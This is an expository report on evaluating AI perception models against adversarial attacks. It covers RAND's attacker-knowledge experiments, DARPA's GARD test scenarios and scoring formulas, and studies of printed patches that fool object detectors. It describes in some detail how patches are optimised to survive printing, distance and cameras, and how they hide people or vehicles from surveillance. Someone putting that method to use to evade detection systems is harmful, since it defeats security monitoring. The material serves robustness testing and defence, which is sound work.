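In 2022 the American research organisation RAND tried to measure how much an attacker gains from each piece of knowledge. For *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs also used in the standard test. The network classified 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. The researchers then attacked it with five levels of knowledge, using the fast gradient sign method, which makes one large change where projected gradient descent makes many small ones. At every level except the highest, the attacker had to train a substitute model, and the researchers assumed that the attacker guessed wrongly about anything unknown.

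| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy (points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the numbers the model had learned | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and design | 63 | 10% |
| Design only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| Neither | 55 | 18% |

Knowing nothing about the model made the attacker only ten points less effective. With ten categories, random guessing would get 10% right, so the model was close to useless in every case. RAND nevertheless advises the US military to protect its models' learned numbers and training data first. The experiment gives little support for those priorities, because knowing the design helped the attacker one point more than knowing the data, and a difference that small means very little in one small experiment.

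Secrecy probably protects a model more in practice than these figures suggest. Zhang and colleagues at RAND point out that CIFAR-10 is very uniform, so the attacker's substitute may have closely resembled the target. Every picture is 32 pixels square and shows a single object from one of ten equally common types. Two networks trained on such pictures are likely to learn similar patterns, and a change that fools one will then often fool the other. Someone attacking a surveillance system would have to guess which objects it detects, how large they appear, and how the camera and compression alter the picture. When the researchers imitated one such difference by blurring the attacker's training pictures, the target's accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%, but blurring is a smaller handicap than not knowing which objects the system detects.

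Other features of the experiment also narrowed the gap. The attacker could change every pixel, and the "wrong" design was a smaller network of the same kind. The attack also took only a single step, whereas an attacker with the real model would probably gain more from a long search than an attacker with an imperfect copy would.

Results elsewhere vary widely. Raff and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attackers who knew everything. But the altered news photographs in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* transferred well from public models to commercial chatbots. Raff and colleagues suggest that transfer can work so well for images because many developers start from the same publicly available networks. An outsider can often guess a good deal about such a system.

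Whole methods can transfer too. Biometric Update reports, as a general observation rather than a measurement, that criminals who beat one identity check can often adapt the method to others with similar suppliers, prompts and thresholds. Some systems do resist attack. The identity-check company Innovatrics announced that hired hackers had tried and failed for 16 days to get fake video past its software, without seeing its code or internal documents (Biometric Update, *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation*). Their knowledge was closer to a real criminal's than anything in the RAND experiment. However, companies tend to announce the tests they pass, and a criminal can spend longer than 16 days.

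### Should testers assume that the attacker knows everything?

Carlini and colleagues apply the cryptographers' rule to defences and assume that the attacker knows how the system works. The two exceptions in Raff and colleagues' case studies support this rule. Customers could take the antivirus program apart at home, and carelessness exposed the face-recognition service's secrets. A system's owner may also not know that a secret has leaked.

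The rule describes typical attackers poorly. Few outsiders can inspect the models in Grosse and colleagues' survey, and attackers who break in to get a model may no longer need to fool it. Raff and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to change a patient's diagnosis. Altering the medical record is far easier than altering a scan so that a model misreads it. Apruzzese and colleagues add that a defence can be worth having even if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because most real attackers are like that.

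The rule is also harder to follow with models than with ciphers, because a model has no small secret that its owner can easily replace. Zhang and colleagues at RAND tried two workarounds. In the first, the owner splits the training data, trains a model on each part and switches to a spare if the current model leaks. With three models, each trained on a third of the data, accuracy against an attacker who knew nothing about the model was 10% to 12%, compared with 18% for one model trained on all the data. In the second, the owner scrambles each picture's pixels in a secret way before giving it to the model. This made attacks much less effective, but the model's accuracy on unattacked pictures fell by 20%.

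Testing with both full and realistic attacker knowledge is therefore better than arguing about which is correct. The realistic test estimates the present risk, and the full-knowledge test estimates the risk after a leak. The difference shows roughly how much secrecy reduces the risk, and so how much the owner should spend on maintaining it.

### Choosing levels for one test

The labels white-box and black-box are too vague to define these levels. Apruzzese and colleagues found papers whose white-box attackers had the training data and others whose white-box attackers didn't. Some black-box attackers had a ready-made substitute model, while others had nothing to train one on. It is clearer to list what the attacker knows and can practise on, and to ask how a real attacker would get each item. For the camera over the shop door, the list might look like this:

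| Thief | Knows | Can practise on |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | That a camera counts people | Nothing |
| Regular customer | Where the camera points and how staff behave | A few visits, without seeing the count |
| Planner | The make of the camera | A similar camera at home, for as long as needed |
| Friend of the installer | The exact software and settings | A perfect copy |

Each step up assumes the thief has done something specific, such as making a few visits, buying a second-hand camera or paying a bribe. The tester can leave out a level if nobody could plausibly reach it, or if anyone who reached it could commit an easier crime instead. The levels would be different for an identity check on a phone. Every attacker can install the app and study it, so the main unknowns are the software on the company's servers and the number of failed attempts it allows.

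The thief's goal and physical means should stay the same at every level. If the planner may carry an umbrella and the stranger may not, the tester can't tell whether the umbrella or the knowledge made the difference. Each level also needs a stated limit on time and money. The tester can use the same search method throughout and give it less information at the levels where the attacker knows less. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests doing this for an attacker who doesn't compute gradients, by having the search try random changes and keep the best.

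Some of the attackers in a test should be people, however, not software. A program with a perfect copy of the camera's model can refine a shirt pattern for weeks without ever trying a somersault. The Marines in Scharre's story needed no access to the system's code, but they had spent six days around it. At the lower levels, a tester may learn more from giving inventive people an afternoon and simple props such as cardboard than from running software.

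Any attack that works for an attacker who knows little about the model should also be included in the tests for attackers who know more, since extra knowledge doesn't stop them from using it. If a better-informed attacker still does worse than a less-informed one, the tester has not searched hard enough for attacks that the better-informed attacker could use.

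## How is a realistic scenario written down and scored?

Once a tester has chosen an attacker, others need a description precise enough to repeat the test and a score for comparing results. The US military research agency DARPA tried to provide both in a four-year programme. DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) invited teams to build defences for image, sound and video models and explained how DARPA would test them. Bruce Draper, who managed GARD, said in *Episode 6* of the Open Source Initiative's podcast in 2023 that about 15 organisations were taking part and that he knew of no larger project of its kind.

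DARPA complained that existing tests often relied on "simplistic measures that are less relevant to security". It also said that one promising defence, which trains a model on the worst small changes a search can find, was slow and protected only against changes of the kind and size used in training. Most research dealt with digital attacks, but a defence that protects only the digital file does nothing against a sticker on a street sign. Researchers also tended to give attackers unlimited computing power and to focus on still-image classifiers, often using very simple pictures.

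When DARPA announced the programme, it said existing defences protected only against specific, predefined attacks. It refused to fund work aimed at stopping just one attack.

### What a GARD scenario had to state

Each scenario needed a threat model and limits on both the attack and the defence. DARPA wanted these to cover what the attacker knew, whether the attack came during training or use, and whether it changed the physical scene or the digital file. They also had to cover computing power and time, because some defences have to work in real time. A scenario could also give some measures more weight than others, for example by penalising one type of error more heavily.

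To keep the tests fair, DARPA planned to have a government evaluator write the scenarios and a separate team build the software to run them. No organisation could both build that software and enter a defence. The testers would adapt published attacks to each scenario. This makes results easier to repeat, but a foreign army may have unpublished methods.

DARPA also ruled out tests on military systems or data. The scenarios were meant to represent general features of real systems, so even a good result would be weak evidence about a particular drone or radio.

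GARD's tests were to become harder in three phases. In the first year, each would use a single sensor, such as one camera or one source of sound. One task was to tell apart 20 speakers with the same language and accent. The next 18 months would add multiple cameras and sound sources, combinations of attacks, and attackers who could query the model. The last 18 months would mix types of sensor, such as sound with video, and let defences adapt or choose what data to collect. Attackers would also get more computing power and full knowledge of the model, although scenarios dated June 2020 already included such "white-box" attacks.

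### One scenario, field by field

Armory is GARD's testing software, and its *Scenarios* describes each test under a standard set of headings. One test is for an object detector that views a town from above.

The first field describes the system, which finds common objects in the street. One version receives only colour pictures, and the other also receives depth readings, which give the distance from the camera to each point in the scene.

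The data are images from CARLA, a driving simulator. Each image contains a green area that the software replaces with the attacker's pattern. The software uses stored lighting information to shade the pattern as if it had been printed and placed in the scene.

The attacker's goal is to make the detector perform worse, for example by hiding a lorry or by making the detector report lorries that aren't there.

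The operating environment is "non-real time", meaning the attacker prepares the pattern beforehand, and "physical-like", meaning the software imitates a physical attack without anyone printing anything.

The attacker can change only the green area of the colour picture. In the version with depth, the attacker can also change the depth readings, by up to three metres in most of the published runs. This is harder to believe, because a flat print can't make the ground look three metres closer. A real attacker would need a solid object or a way to interfere with the sensor.

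Armory scores the detector by mean average precision and by how often it makes particular kinds of error. The disappearance rate is the share of real objects that the detector misses, and hallucinations are boxes it draws where there is no object. Armory also records how often the detector finds an object but gives it the wrong label.

Finally, each scenario has baseline attacks and a baseline defence for comparison with new defences. Here the attacks are two known ways of designing patches. The defence is JPEG compression, which may discard part of the attacker's pattern along with other fine detail.

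Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives results for 20 overhead pictures. Under the stronger attack, the colour detector's mean average precision fell from 0.65 to 0.05. It missed 80% of real objects, up from 29%, and false boxes rose from 3 to 56 per picture. The extra figures matter because 56 false boxes might well alert an operator, which would not help somebody trying to move a vehicle unnoticed.

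The written scenario, however, doesn't include an operator or the detector's purpose. An earlier version of Armory's *Scenarios* was more specific about some systems. In a test of a model that labels overhead pictures by type of scene, a person was either glancing at the results or not watching. The attacker wanted to avoid detection or to draw attention to places of no interest. Changes had to be unnoticeable at a quick glance, and a patch could cover at most a quarter of the picture.

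That test also required the attacker to make the same change to every picture. A physical attacker can't repaint the scene for each frame, so this rule brought the digital test closer to a physical one. Even with this rule, a faint change cut accuracy from 93% to 6%, and a patch cut it to 23%.

### How realistic were the scenarios?

DARPA had planned at least one physical test in each phase, with digital or simulated tests making up the rest. Armory's published scenarios for attacks on deployed models are mostly of the second sort:

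| Scenario | How the attack reaches the model | Main simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Images: overhead scene labelling | Digital, prepared offline | No printing or camera |
| Images: photographs of printed patches | Physical | The patches are fixed, so the attacker can't respond to a new defence |
| Images: overhead and street-level detection | Pattern rendered into a simulated scene | No real print or camera |
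| Video: recognising actions | Digital, prepared offline | The attacker edits the file directly |
| Video: tracking pedestrians | Pattern rendered into simulated video | No real print or camera |
| Audio: identifying speakers | Digital, prepared offline | Perfect acoustic channel |
| Audio: transcribing speech | Digital, prepared offline | Perfect acoustic channel, or one with a simulated echo |

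A perfect acoustic channel means the sound reaches the model exactly as the attacker made it, with no loudspeaker, room or microphone in between. The earlier speech scenario also required the attacker's added noise to have less than a hundredth of the speech's power.

Some of these simplifications are reasonable for particular attackers. The video scenario for recognising actions assumes that the attacker made the video and edited it before distributing it, as happens with website uploads. Assuming a perfect acoustic channel is equally reasonable for an attacker who submits a sound file. An attacker using a printed pattern would also have to prepare it offline. The tracking scenarios sensibly require the pattern to stay the same throughout the video, even though the camera's view of it changes.

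### Would anyone bother?

Armory's format starts with an attacker who has already decided to attack. Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommend an earlier step, a threat assessment. It begins with what the system does for its owner and how accurate it needs to be, followed by four questions:

1. Does the opponent want to interfere with this system or its mission?
2. What could the opponent plausibly do to change the model's output?
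3. What would that cost the opponent?
4. What could the owner do about it, and at what cost?

RAND's own study shows how the answers can change the value of a test. RAND imagined a military force searching for an important enemy target with cameras, radar and intercepted signals. Software searches the data, and people check anything it finds. The enemy has a clear motive and could either hide the target or use decoys to overwhelm the people checking, but RAND studied only hiding.

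RAND used the second question to rule out digital attacks, because an enemy that had broken into the searchers' network could do more destructive things there. It therefore assumed that the enemy had to change something physical. One possibility was a corner reflector, a metal shape about a foot wide that bounces radar back and appears as a bright spot. Reflectors are cheap and easy to carry.

In a simulation, putting a reflector at the centre of each vehicle cut the radar model's mean average precision from 57% to 32%, while scattering reflectors at random had no effect. When RAND retrained the model on pictures with reflectors, its score recovered to 56%. A reflector's bright spot might also prompt a person to look more closely. RAND concluded that the tactic was a poor choice, although the attack had worked against the original model.

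Armory's scenarios cover part of the third question, because some count the computing time an attack needs, but none count printing, travel or the risk of getting caught. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025) describes a newer DARPA programme whose score includes the attacker's time and cost.

### Two scores for a defence

DARPA chose two main scores, which compare four measurements of accuracy:

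- N: no attack and no defence
- P: under attack, with no defence
- B: under attack, with the baseline defence
- M: under attack, with the new defence

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares the accuracy restored by the new defence with the accuracy restored by the baseline:

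DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a model is 90% accurate normally and 10% accurate under attack. The baseline defence raises accuracy under attack to 30%, and a new defence raises it to 50%. The new defence has restored 40 of the 80 lost points, so its DFOM is 0.5. The baseline restored 20 points, so the new defence's DIBD is 40/20, or 2, even though the model still gets half its answers wrong under attack.

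DARPA set these targets, with DFOM first and DIBD second:

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 2 | 0.95 and 3 |
| Sound and video | 0.3 and 1.3 | 0.7 and 10 | 0.95 and 100 |

The last figure is strange because no defence can restore more than 100 percentage points, so a DIBD above 100 requires a baseline that restores less than one point. In the example above, even a defence that restored all the lost accuracy would score only 80/20, or 4. DARPA may have expected the baselines to be almost useless for sound and video, which had been studied much less than images. In that case, the target depends more on the weakness of the baseline than on the strength of the new defence.

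Armory's video results show how much this matters. A model that recognises actions got 92% of 100 unaltered videos right, and the baseline defence was video compression. The last column gives the DIBD of an imaginary defence that brings accuracy all the way back to 92%:

| Attack | P | B | DIBD of the imaginary defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint changes to selected frames | 0% | 81% | 1.1 |
| Patterned border over 10% of the picture | 0% | 3% | 31 |
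| Patterned border over 15% | 0% | 1% | 92 |
| Patterned border over 20% | 0% | 0% | Undefined |
| Patch over 10% | 2% | 1% | −90 |

DARPA preferred DIBD for comparing defences across scenarios, reasoning that a consistent baseline would account for some scenarios being harder to defend than others. Here the compression baseline is consistent, yet a perfect result can score anywhere from −90 to 92. DARPA's example of a baseline was the training method of Mądry and colleagues, which might have given steadier scores than compression.

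A weak baseline can also make a weak defence look strong. With depth readings, the overhead detector scored 0.14 under the stronger attack, and the baseline defence, compression, raised that to 0.16. A new defence could reach a DIBD of 3 by raising the score to 0.20, still far below the 0.66 the detector scored without an attack.

The results are even stranger when the baseline defence lowers the score. Under the weaker attack, the colour version of the overhead detector scored 0.43 without compression and 0.40 with it. A defence that cut the score to 0.10 would have a DIBD of 11 but a DFOM of −1.5. The negative DFOM shows that the defence did harm, so testers should report both scores. With only 20 pictures, the gap of 0.03 may also be chance. In Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, compression also made speech recognition worse, raising a recogniser's word error rate under one attack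 from 46% to 53%.

DARPA knew that scores would vary between samples of inputs and asked teams to show the whole spread. It also wanted the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the results, which could mean either that nine samples in ten must reach the target or that one in ten is enough.

### What the scores hide

Neither score includes the new defence's accuracy without an attack, because N belongs to the undefended model. This can be a serious omission. In Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations*, a tracker following several pedestrians scored 0.55 normally and 0.48 under the weaker of two attacks. Adding compression as a defence reduced its normal score to 0.42, a larger drop than the attack caused. Under attack, the defended tracker scored 0.34. The loss can be smaller. In the final test in Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*, compression lowered a single-pedestrian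 tracker's normal score from 0.52 to 0.45 and raised its score under attack from 0.15 to 0.17.

The scores also depend on how hard the tester tried to beat the defence. In the test that labelled overhead scenes, compression raised accuracy under the faint change from 6% to 40%. But the testers had designed that change for the undefended model, and an adaptive attack might have lowered that figure. For the colour version of the overhead detector, Armory has no results for compression against the stronger patch, because the software couldn't calculate gradients through the compression step. The only published result with a defence therefore comes from the weaker attack. DARPA warned that a simpler measure, N − M, could be gamed with a weak attack. DFOM has the same weakness, since a weak attack on the new defence inflates M.

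After retraining, RAND's radar model had a DFOM of (56 − 32) / (57 − 32), or 0.96, just above DARPA's final target. But the model had only learned to cope with one size of reflector in one position, and RAND expected that larger reflectors could hide everything in the scene.

Average accuracy may also not show whether the attacker succeeded. In one set of speech tests, the attacker wanted the recogniser to write a particular phrase, but Armory compared the output with what the speaker had said. A word error rate of 103% shows that the transcript was useless, but not whether it contained the attacker's phrase. A 2022 update added an attacker who wants a transcript with the opposite meaning but few wrong words, and a measure of how the transcript's meaning relates to that of the spoken sentence. Dropping "not" from an order would achieve this attacker's goal but barely affect the word error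 rate.

DARPA asked for other measures alongside the two scores: the knowledge and number of queries an attack required, the types of error, and the computing time and energy a defence used. A defence could meet its targets and still be too slow or expensive to use.

### What became of GARD

DARPA does not appear to have published DFOM or DIBD scores for the defences that GARD produced, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them met the targets. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reports that in 2024 Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, described the defences as state of the art, but it gives no figures. Draper was more cautious the year before. He doubted that any single defence would stay perfect for ever, and regretted that the field had no measure like encryption key length, which gives cryptographers a rough idea of how secure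 a system is.

By 2021, DARPA had released many of the GARD programme's tools to the public, including Armory, a set of photographs of printed patches, and Google's "test dummies" (DARPA, 2021). The dummies are defences with known faults on which researchers can practise finding weaknesses. DARPA said that developers often expected a defence to work against many attacks, then found that a slight variation beat it. DARPA's *GARD* credits the tools to Google, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and the company Two Six Technologies.

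By March 2024, DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which promotes the use of AI across the US military. DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in the 2024 budget year and nothing for 2025, because the work was ending.

Two Six Technologies has reworked its Armory software into armory-library, which it recommends to anyone outside the original programme. IBM's main contribution, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, is also still under development. It provides attacks and defences for images, video, audio and other data, mostly for people who build models. HEART, a smaller version for military testers, is part of the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, a collection of Pentagon testing tools. HEART includes guides and an interface for people who write little code.

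These successors help testers run attacks more than they help them decide which attacks matter. The new Armory library contains no sample tests, although its makers publish examples separately. A tester who wants to know whether a thief can beat a shop camera still has to specify the thief's goal, budget and equipment, such as an umbrella.

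## Do attacks on still images survive printing, distance and the camera?

An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that makes a model err when it appears in a scene. Attackers usually design patches on a computer, as files of exact colour values. The printer, the light in the room, the lens and the camera's software all alter a printed patch before it reaches the model. Most comparisons have found that patches work less well in real photographs than on the computer, but how much less depends heavily on the camera's position.

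### From the printer to the model

Printers can't reproduce every colour a screen can show. For *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the colours came out about 46% less vivid on average. Designers often penalise unprintable colours while optimising a patch, but they usually use a generic list of colours instead of measuring their own printer.

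Losing those colours may weaken a patch less than expected. Shrestha and colleagues designed one patch from evenly spaced colours and another from colours their printer could produce, then tested both on vehicles in simulated drone pictures. The printable patch was more effective against three of six models that label every pixel, and less effective against two of four object detectors.

Distance removes fine detail. In the same simulation, a patch 256 dots wide was only about 36 pixels wide in the picture, so each pixel averaged a block roughly seven dots across. This averaging removes the contrast between neighbouring dots, so attacks that depend on that contrast are lost. A slanted view also squashes the pattern, and lighting changes its colours and contrast.

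Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 kinds of printed patch from three, six and nine metres, at various angles and under five levels of light. The attacks weakened with distance and in brighter light. Average precision in detecting people rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back. The physical test had only 540 frames, or 18 per patch, while the benchmark's digital part had 94,000 images.

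The camera's processor then removes noise, sharpens edges and adjusts brightness, which can destroy or strengthen an adversarial pattern. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) made patterns that fooled a classifier 92% of the time behind the camera processor they targeted, but did not fool the same classifier behind other processors. A tester who replaces the real camera with a more convenient one may therefore misjudge whether an attack works, even with an exact copy of the model.

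Attackers can prepare for unknown cameras too. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks Against Person Detection*, Wei et al. (2024) optimized patches against a simulated camera while adjusting its settings to make the patches fail. The resulting patches hid people from detectors in images taken with two cameras and four smartphones.

### Designing for many views

The usual way to make a pattern survive all this is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*. The standard attack looks for a change that works in one picture. Expectation over transformation looks for a change that works on average over many simulated views of the same object:

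maximise E[ log P(y′ | t(x′)) − λ · D(t(x′), t(x)) ] over x′, with t drawn at random from T

x is the object's original surface pattern and x′ is the attacker's version. Each t is one way of viewing the object, with a particular angle, distance, light and amount of camera noise, and t(x′) is the resulting picture. T describes the range of views and how likely each one is. P is the probability the model gives to y′, the label the attacker wants. D measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how much that difference counts against the attacker's pattern. E is the average over all the views.

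The search uses projected gradient descent, like the standard test, but draws a few new random views at each step and estimates the average from them.

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with patterns designed this way, and photographed each 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier called the turtle a rifle in 82% of the photographs and a turtle in 2%. It called the baseball an espresso in 59% and a baseball in 10%. No photograph of an ordinary print of either object fooled it. The experiment showed that a physical object can fool a classifier from many directions, although the attackers had full knowledge of the model and controlled the objects' whole surface.

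An attack that has to work from a wider range of views generally needs a more visible change, so an attack that has to work from every side is less subtle than the standard test assumes.

The benefit of simulating different views also depends on which changes are simulated. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) built 3D computer models of real scenes from photographs, added patches and rendered each scene from more than 2,400 views. Patches designed without expectation over transformation almost never worked away from the view they were designed for. Simulating changes in angle, position and size gave most of the benefit, while simulating only blur, noise and compression gave almost none. Adding a penalty for unprintable colours made little difference.

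### Sixty patches in public places

*APRICOT*, by Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) at MITRE, was the first public collection of photographs of physical patches in everyday settings. They designed 60 patches to make a detector report an object that wasn't there, such as an apple, a cat or a suitcase. Each of the ten target objects had a round and a square patch for each of three detectors. In the summer of 2019, twenty volunteers photographed the printed patches, which were about 25 cm across, in parks, streets and other public places. They took 1,011 photographs with their phones, choosing the distances and angles themselves.

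Braunegg and colleagues also pasted the patches digitally into ordinary pictures. The table shows how often each detector fell for patches designed against it, first by reporting the attacker's chosen object and then by reporting any object where the patch was:

| Detector | Chosen object, digital | Chosen object, photographed | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
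| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The photographed patches were also smaller than the digital ones, usually filling about 2% of the picture rather than 5% to 25%. Among patches that filled less than a tenth of the picture, Faster R-CNN reported the chosen object for 7% of the digital patches and 15% of the photographed ones. Size, rather than printing and photography, therefore seems to account for much of the fall in reports of the chosen object. It doesn't account for the fall in reports of any object, which went from 80% to 41% for the same small patches.

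Some of the reports of "any object" may have little to do with the attack. Detectors often mistook square patches for kites and round ones for doughnuts, and a brightly coloured disc might look like a doughnut without any optimisation.

The patches were also easy to spot. Braunegg and colleagues trained a detector on pictures with similar patches pasted in, and it found 98% of the printed ones. A detector trained on patches of random noise did equally well, so bright colours and busy texture were probably enough to reveal them. An attacker who knew about this check could try a plainer design.

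APRICOT is now mainly useful as a baseline. Its designers simulated rotation and changes in size, but not how a patch slants when seen from the side, even though 60% of the photographs were taken at an angle. Later patches were designed for more of these conditions.

### A vase, two bulbs and a sheet of paper

APRICOT's volunteers varied many conditions at once, so their photographs don't show the separate effect of a lamp or a few inches of distance. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero (2020), in *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples*, controlled the conditions tightly. They fixed a camera five inches from a sheet of clear plastic and placed a green vase behind the plastic, in front of a black board. They mounted a two-inch patch on the plastic, designed to hide the vase from a detector. They varied the vase's distance from the plastic (five settings), the position of the patch (two)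 and the light bulb (two), and recorded 500 frames in each of the 20 resulting conditions. They tested three patches, a square of white paper and no patch.

Small changes in the patch's position or the lighting had large effects. With an LED bulb and the vase 15 inches behind the plastic, the best patch hid the vase from the detector in all 500 frames. When the patch was slightly off centre, the detector found the vase in 479 frames. With another patch in the central position and the vase at the same distance, the detector found it in one frame under a halogen bulb and in all 500 under the LED.

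The detector was also erratic without an attack. With the vase an inch behind the plastic under the LED, it never found the bare vase, but it found it every time once white paper covered part of the view. Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero therefore proposed a score that subtracts the failures that happen without a patch:

S(P, E) = average over all conditions e in E of (f₀(e) − f_P(e)) / n

Here f₀(e) is the number of detections without a patch in condition e, f_P(e) is the number with patch P, and n is the number of frames. A score of 1 means that the detector found the vase in every frame without the patch and in no frame with it. A negative score means that the detector found the vase more often with the patch than without it.

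The three adversarial patches scored 0.54, 0.42 and 0.14. The white paper scored 0.24, higher than one of the patches, probably because it blocked the view. The patch stayed close to the camera while the vase moved back, so at longer distances the patch covered much of the vase. A patch stuck to a vase would look smaller as the vase moved away.

The score doesn't show whether the patch was weak or the detector was already failing. It also counts detections instead of frames, and in one condition the detector drew two boxes on the vase, giving 955 detections in 500 frames. Counting each frame once would raise the 0.42 score to about 0.47. None of the scores differed significantly from zero. Five hundred frames of a motionless scene are nearly identical, so the real sample is 20 arrangements of one vase.

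Shrestha and colleagues compared every attack with an unoptimised design of the same size, and this use of a control has held up better than the numerical results. In one run, a detector missed 5.3% of vehicles carrying the adversarial patch and 3.4% of those carrying the unoptimised one, so most of the apparent success came from putting any object on the roof.

### Recent comparisons of prints and pixels

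*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) tested the same patches on screen and in print. The tests used two detectors and five objects, including a car, a cup and a stop sign, with the camera half a metre away. The detectors' average confidence was 0.97 without a patch, 0.66 with a digital patch and 0.90 with one printed on a $35,000 machine.

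Printing removed most of the attack's effect, but the attack was weak even before printing, since many detectors would still report an object at a confidence of 0.66. Biton and colleagues used the default settings of IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and a better-prepared patch might have kept more of its effect when printed.

They also replaced the printer with a projector, which throws a pattern onto the object. A camera photographs the result, and software adjusts the pattern and repeats the process. In one example, the projected pattern hid a cup from a detector that had recognised it with full confidence when it carried a printed patch. The attacker needs a clear view of the object, a suitable surface and enough time, so the method suits a parked car better than a moving one.

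The most informative recent comparison is by Yuan and Zhang, who tested their 3D models against real photographs. They printed patches designed to make a classifier give a particular wrong label and attached them to seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. They took about 305 photographs of each object. For every photograph, they also predicted the result in two ways, by digitally warping the patch and pasting it into a picture of the scene, and by rendering their 3D model from the same viewpoint.

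| Distance | Angle | Success in photographs | Predicted by pasting | Predicted by 3D model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 63% | 50% | 59% |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30% | 58% | 32% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 60% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 m | Under 15° | 61% | 44% | 64% |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49% | 47% | 53% |
| 1 to 3 m | Over 45° | 67% | 56% | 62% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 25% | 14% | 42% |
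| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20% | 8% | 35% |
| All | All | 45% | 52% | 46% |

Digital tests can overestimate or underestimate how well a real patch works. Pasted patches predicted 60% success for close, steep views where the real patch almost never worked, and they underestimated the real patch beyond three metres, even though the overall figures for photographs and pasted patches are only about six points apart. The 3D model did better, although its near-perfect overall figure comes partly from errors that cancel out. Yuan and Zhang accept that it is less reliable at long range, and they based their main conclusions on closer views.

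The attack's success didn't decline smoothly in the photographs either. It did very badly at steep angles under one metre, but steep angles gave the highest success rate between one and three metres. There were only seven objects, so this pattern may reflect which objects people photographed from each position. The target was also a classifier running alone, not a car's complete sign-reading system.

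Other recent papers report better results for attackers. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success after printing and in real scenes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* describes a test in which a pedestrian wore a patch on a sheet of A4 paper and was filmed from a car approaching from 20 metres away. The new patch kept the pedestrian undetected for longer than rival designs, but the paper acknowledges that weather, light and the car's position varied between recordings. Both papers test attacks they introduce, so their researchers had a reason to look for conditions where those attacks do well.

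### Hiding a person from a surveillance camera

A road sign is flat and rigid, and drivers approach it along a predictable path. Someone trying to evade a surveillance camera has to wear the pattern, and *UV-Attack* (2025) explains that bodies change pose and clothes crease in ways that simple simulated rotations don't capture. However, the wearer can choose a large, colourful pattern, because it attracts less suspicion on a shirt than on a stop sign.

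Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the person detector. They built patches from blocks of flat colour, which should survive distance better than fine detail. To compare designs fairly, they displayed the patches on a screen held against life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, which stayed still when the screen switched patches. They used a blank screen and random noise as controls.

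In digital tests, the two new patches cut the detector's average precision from 100% to 22% and 16%, while an older design cut it to 25%. In the laboratory, at distances of two to nine metres and angles of up to 45° to either side, the new patches usually did better than the old one, but the results jumped erratically from one distance to the next. When real people wore patches, the detector usually found them if they turned or moved. Bagley and colleagues didn't report physical results against detectors that the patches weren't designed for, because those results were too poor.

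This test is careful, but the detector it attacks, YOLOv2, dates from 2016, so it is a fairly easy target. Because the test uses a screen, it measures the effects of distance, angle and camera but not those of printing or creased fabric.

Some researchers report much stronger results with worn patches. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports that the detector completely failed to notice volunteers wearing printed patches 24 cm square. There were 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, and even 20 successes out of 20 would be compatible with a patch that fails about one time in seven. *DAP* (Guesmi et al., 2024) reports 82% success digitally and 65% on smart cameras with a pattern designed to tolerate creases. Those two figures come from different detectors, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much printing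 weakened the attack.

Averages over many positions may also understate the risk from a fixed camera. Customers pass the camera over the shop door at roughly the same distance and angle, under the same lights. A thief who knows this can design a shirt for that narrow range of views, which is easier than fooling a camera from every position. A tester should photograph the shirt from the camera's position, under the shop's lights, and include a plain shirt for comparison.

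## Why is full-motion video harder to test than still images?

Full-motion video is continuous video, usually from an aircraft or drone, that people or software monitor as it arrives. Many systems that analyse it link detections over time, and some models take in several frames at once. A detector working alone analyses each frame separately. Zhang and colleagues at RAND, who filmed patches from a drone, described object-recognition systems this way and therefore saw no practical difference between such video and still images.

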